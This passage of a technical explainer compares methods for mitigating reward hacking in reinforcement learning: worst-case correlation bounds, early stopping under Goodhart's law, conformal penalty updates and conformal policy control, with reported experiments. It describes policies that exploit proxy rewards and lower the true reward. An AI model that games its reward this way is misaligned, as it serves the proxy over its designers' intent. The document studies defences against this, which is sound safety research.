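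Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later tried the strengths that the formula gives for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. On the tomato task, the true reward stayed below 1 with every one, compared with about 6 for the base policy and 9.1 with a separately tuned strength. An exact optimiser with the right correlation would never do worse than the base policy, so the practical algorithm must differ from the theory. One likely reason is that the original training gave the discriminator too few updates to measure the distance accurately.

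### When nobody knows the correlation

Liu and colleagues also derived a tighter bound by asking which true reward would be worst for the policy among all those with correlation r to the proxy. With g for the proxy gain, the bound is

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

For a policy that always takes D, the original bound allows a loss of 72 standard deviations. The new bound allows 6.5, which is exactly what the policy loses. For a policy that always takes C, the original bound allows a loss of 26 and the new one allows 1.7, although the policy gains 1.4.

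They trained policies to maximise this worst case for nine assumed correlations:

| Environment | Base policy's true reward | Assumed correlations that beat it | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8.24 | 0.13 |
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | −733 | −1,428 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −11.0 | −19.3 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −33.3 | −169.3 |

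No assumed correlation beat the base policy in all four environments. Assuming a low correlation wasn't a safe fallback either, because a value of 0.1 did worse than the base policy in every environment. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, but that would have failed in the pandemic and glucose tasks. They chose their own settings based on the calculated worst case, which doesn't require the true reward. With those settings, their policies had better worst cases than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method in most tests, but similar true rewards overall.

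They acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown. One suggestion is to label a sample with true rewards and use the low end of a confidence interval for r. This would help with ordinary sampling noise, but not if the only harmful action never appears in the sample. Another suggestion, which they have not tested, is to minimise the largest regret over all possible correlations.

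### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes limiting how long training runs instead of adding a penalty. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Here, the true reward rises at first and then falls as training on the proxy continues.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Training on the proxy starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle θ between the proxy and true directions is less than 90°. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. Each additional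 face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy return rises more slowly for the same distance moved.

The rule is to stop before the first update for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · (the fastest possible rate)

With θ = 30°, training stops when the rate drops below half the maximum. After that point, the return would fall for at least one reward function within 30° of the proxy. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

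The experiments used small gridworlds, random environments and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise.

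Setting θ too high stops training sooner than necessary but is safe. If θ is too low, the result can be as bad as training with no safeguard. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy visits each state and action, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

In the four-action example, θ is 155°, so even the first step in the proxy's direction lowers the true reward. The angle is so large because it gives every action equal weight, whereas the correlation gives D a weight of only 1%. A commenter on the forum post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* raised this issue with the example of a colonial bounty on dead snakes. The number of dead snakes was a good proxy until people started farming snakes for the bounty, after which it wasn't even roughly right. One of the paper's authors agreed that proxies often seem close to the true reward only for the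 behaviour people have seen, and said the work was most useful where trainers can estimate the angle during training.

Another commenter predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game that rewards moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit. If the agent had to allow for the possibility that the true reward favours falling into pits, it would stop training before it learned to clear the first one. A reply pointed out that a small enough θ rules out such a perverse reward, but conceded that it is an open question how to establish that θ is that small. The rule therefore suits tasks where avoiding a drop in the true reward matters much more than performance, and where someone can measure the proxy's accuracy well beyond familiar behaviour.

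### Raising the penalty after observed harm

If people can observe harm after it happens, they can adjust the strength without knowing a correlation or an angle. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, update it after every decision. For a penalty strength β, their rule becomes

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η · (ℓₜ − ε)

where ℓₜ is the observed loss, between 0 and 1, ε is the average loss that people will tolerate, and η is the step size. With ε = 0.05 and η = 1, a harmful decision with a loss of 1 raises β by 0.95, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel one harmful one.

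The guarantee requires that enough caution is safe. There must be a strength β_safe such that K decisions in a row at that strength or above always have an average loss of at most ε. K can be greater than 1 because a moving robot, for example, may need several steps to get out of someone's way. If the starting strength is no more than one step size above β_safe, then after t decisions, for any t of at least K,

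average loss ≤ ε + ( (β_safe − β₁)/η + K ) / t

The proof adds up the updates to β. Losses above the tolerated average push β up, but β can't rise far beyond β_safe because losses are low there. The result needs no assumptions about how the environment behaves, even if an adversary chooses the events. If no strength were safe, β could keep rising while the harm continued. In the four-action example, even an unlimited KL penalty only restores the base policy, which takes D once in a hundred decisions, so the rule couldn't keep the long-run rate of D below 1%.

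The rule can separate the two versions of D. If D is harmful and ε is 0.05, β settles near 5, where the policy takes D 5% of the time. If D is worth 10 and does no harm, β falls until the policy takes D nearly every time. But when D is harmful, the policy at β = 5 has a true value of 1.47, less than the base policy's 1.62. The rule controls how often harm occurs, but the designer still has to decide how much harm to accept for the extra reward.

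Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded pedestrian movements. At three of four step sizes, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the smallest step size, it reacted too slowly and hit someone. A planner that ignored people took under 9 seconds but also had a collision. A planner with a fixed strong penalty never reached the goal. In a simulated factory, the rule set the speed of a conveyor belt and kept failed grasps within the 5% target. The rule did as well as a controller that was given the best speed for that target.

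The rule fails if nobody observes the harm, because each apparently harmless decision weakens the penalty. It also reacts only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

### Limiting a new policy before using it

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The combined policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

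min( π_new(a | s), c · π_safe(a | s) )

A very small c recovers the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy. The method starts with a small c and raises it for as long as the following estimate stays within the tolerated loss:

( Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ + w_max · B ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max )

Each recorded loss ℓᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which is the combined policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the safe policy's. The extra term adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss, B, and the largest possible weight, w_max. The average loss is then at most the tolerated level plus a margin that depends on how much c could change if one record were replaced.

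In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biological design problem. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Limits that allowed somewhat over 60% to break them gave slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. The method needs a safe policy whose average loss is already within the tolerated level, and new situations must resemble the recorded ones. Its guarantee applies to the average over many decisions, not to any particular action.

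The imaginary record helps with the problem that made the correlation estimate fail. Suppose the safe policy's 50 records are all harmless and include no D, and the tolerated loss is 5%. A policy that takes D 5% of the time has an estimated loss of 9%, so the method rejects it. One that takes D 2% of the time has an estimated loss of 4%, so it passes. If D turns out to be harmless, records of it accumulate and later rounds can allow it more often.
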